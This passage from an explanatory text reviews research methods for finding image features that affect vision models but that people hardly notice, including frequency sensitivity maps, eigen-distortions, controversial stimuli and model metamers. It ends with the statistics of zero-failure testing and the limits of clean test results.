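Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, instead calculate sensitivity from the model's *gradient*, which gives the effect of a tiny change to each pixel. The tester doesn't have to add every wave separately, but needs access to the model's internal calculations. They found that the frequencies a model is most sensitive to depend on its training data, training method and design, so a sensitivity map made before retraining may be wrong afterwards.

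Even an accurate map can be misleading because it shows an average over many images, so a weakness that affects only yield signs might not show up among thousands of other pictures. The map also shows the effect of only one wave at a time, while a stripe with a sharp edge contains many. Lamp flicker differs from these waves because it multiplies the brightness of the scene instead of adding a fixed pattern.

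Yin and colleagues found a case where frequencies alone gave the wrong prediction. They trained a model on artificial noise with the same average mix of frequencies as fog. The map showed that the model had become more robust to broad patterns, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. A developer should use the map to choose further tests, and test real recordings before deciding a fix has worked.

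### Comparing models with people

A frequency map shows what disturbs a model, but not whether people would notice it. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, compared the two directly. They began with a photograph and a model, and calculated which small changes to the photograph would alter the model's internal responses the most and the least. If *f*(*x*) is the model's response to image *x*, the calculation uses the matrix

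$$J=\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{T}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

The derivative ∂*f*/∂*x* measures how strongly each response depends on each pixel. The *eigenvectors* of *J* are patterns of change across the whole image, and each has an *eigenvalue* λ that measures its effect on the model. If the model resembles human vision, the strength at which people first notice a pattern should be proportional to 1/√λ, so a pattern with an eigenvalue 100 times larger should be visible at a tenth of the strength.

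The researchers tested these predictions with six photographs. Participants saw the original and an altered version for one second each and chose the one that looked more distorted. After 120 trials for each pattern, the researchers calculated how strong the pattern had to be for the participant to choose correctly 75% of the time. Ten people took part in the tests of VGG16, an object-recognition network, and 19 in tests of models trained to predict how people rate image quality.

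Three of the rating models had done similarly well on an ordinary test, where their predictions correlated at 0.82 to 0.86 with human ratings not used in training. The new test showed clear differences between them. The best model, which imitated the early stages of human vision and had only 12 adjustable values, predicted what people would notice much better than a general-purpose network with 436,908 values, even though the larger network had scored slightly higher on the ratings.

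The important patterns for hidden channels are those that strongly affect a model but that people can hardly see. People also easily saw some changes that had almost no effect on the deeper layers of VGG16. This opposite mismatch can be dangerous too, but it is a different fault.

*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) points out that the method uses only the two extreme patterns. Two models with similar extremes would look alike even if they differed in the patterns in between. The calculation also describes small changes to a single image, so it could miss a large change or one that develops over several frames.

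Golan and colleagues compared models with each other before involving people. Their software adjusted an image until model A saw one digit in it and model B saw another. It used the score

$$c=\min\{p_A(a),\;1-p_A(b),\;p_B(b),\;1-p_B(a)\}$$

where *p*<sub>A</sub>(*a*) is model A's estimate of the probability that the image contains digit *a*. The score is high only if each model is confident about its own digit and rejects the other's. At least one of the models must then be wrong, so the researchers didn't need to know the right answer in advance.

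The first experiment used nine models trained to read handwritten digits, which gave 36 pairs. Thirty people viewed 720 of the new images, 20 for each pair, and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. They rated how likely each image was to contain each digit from 0 to 9. Many images that ordinary classifiers confidently labeled as digits looked meaningless to people. The model that came closest to human answers had learned what each digit looks like, not only how to tell digits apart. No model fully matched people's answers in this experiment or in a second one with small photographs.

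A developer could use the same approach to compare a model with another trained on pictures from different cameras. A disagreement might reveal that one of them relies on camera traces. But if both had learned the same trace, they could give the same wrong answer. Failing to find an image on which the models disagree also doesn't prove that none exists.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for metamers, which are physically different inputs that a system treats as the same. They recorded a model's internal activity for a natural picture or sound, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activity. They accepted a match only if the two activity patterns were much closer than those for random pairs of natural examples and the model gave both inputs the same label.

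They then asked people to identify the new inputs. For pictures, 22 people tested metamers from five models and 21 tested metamers from five others trained on larger collections. Participants chose from 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. For sound, 20 people tried to identify a spoken word from 793 possibilities. People could often recognise inputs made to match an early stage of a model. For pictures made to match the last stages, recognition fell almost to chance, although the models still gave the original labels. Many of the pictures looked like plain noise.

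Such a picture contains enough information for the model to answer "dog", but not enough for a person to do so. This is strong evidence that the model and the person use different information. It does not identify a hidden channel in a real camera, because a lens may never produce that noise and anyone looking at the picture would see that something was wrong.

Changes to training and design made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but did not make them fully recognisable. Other models also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise, so much of the mismatch was specific to each model. A developer could therefore use other models to pick out suspicious metamers before paying people to look at them. *MAME* describes a search that adapts to people's responses, which could focus their time on the most informative pictures.

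### What a clean result can establish

Tests on models find pixel patterns that may never occur in practice, and bench tests find physical signals that may not affect the model's output, so testers can use each to guide the other. If a heat map shows errors with broad horizontal waves, the tester has good reason to try flickering lamps. If a camera records a false colour under infrared light, the tester can run the recording through the model to see whether the colour affects the output.

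When the tests find nothing, statistics can put a limit on the remaining risk. If a share *p* of all conditions causes a failure, the chance that *n* random, independent tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. This falls to 5% when

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one condition in 1,000 causes a failure. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests, again with no failures.

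The limit applies only to the kinds of conditions that the tester sampled. If every test used steady light, three million successes would be no evidence about flicker. The checks for camera and file traces have the same weakness, because someone has to name a setting before testing whether a model responds to it. To prove that no hidden channel remained, a developer would need to know everything that can affect the input and how the model responds to every combination, and nobody has a complete list of those influences for a camera on a real road.

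A clean result can also go out of date, because a new type of street lamp, an update to the camera's software, a different resizing library or a retrained model can create a channel that did not exist during the original tests. Developers should keep the test recordings and settings so they can repeat the most informative tests after each change.
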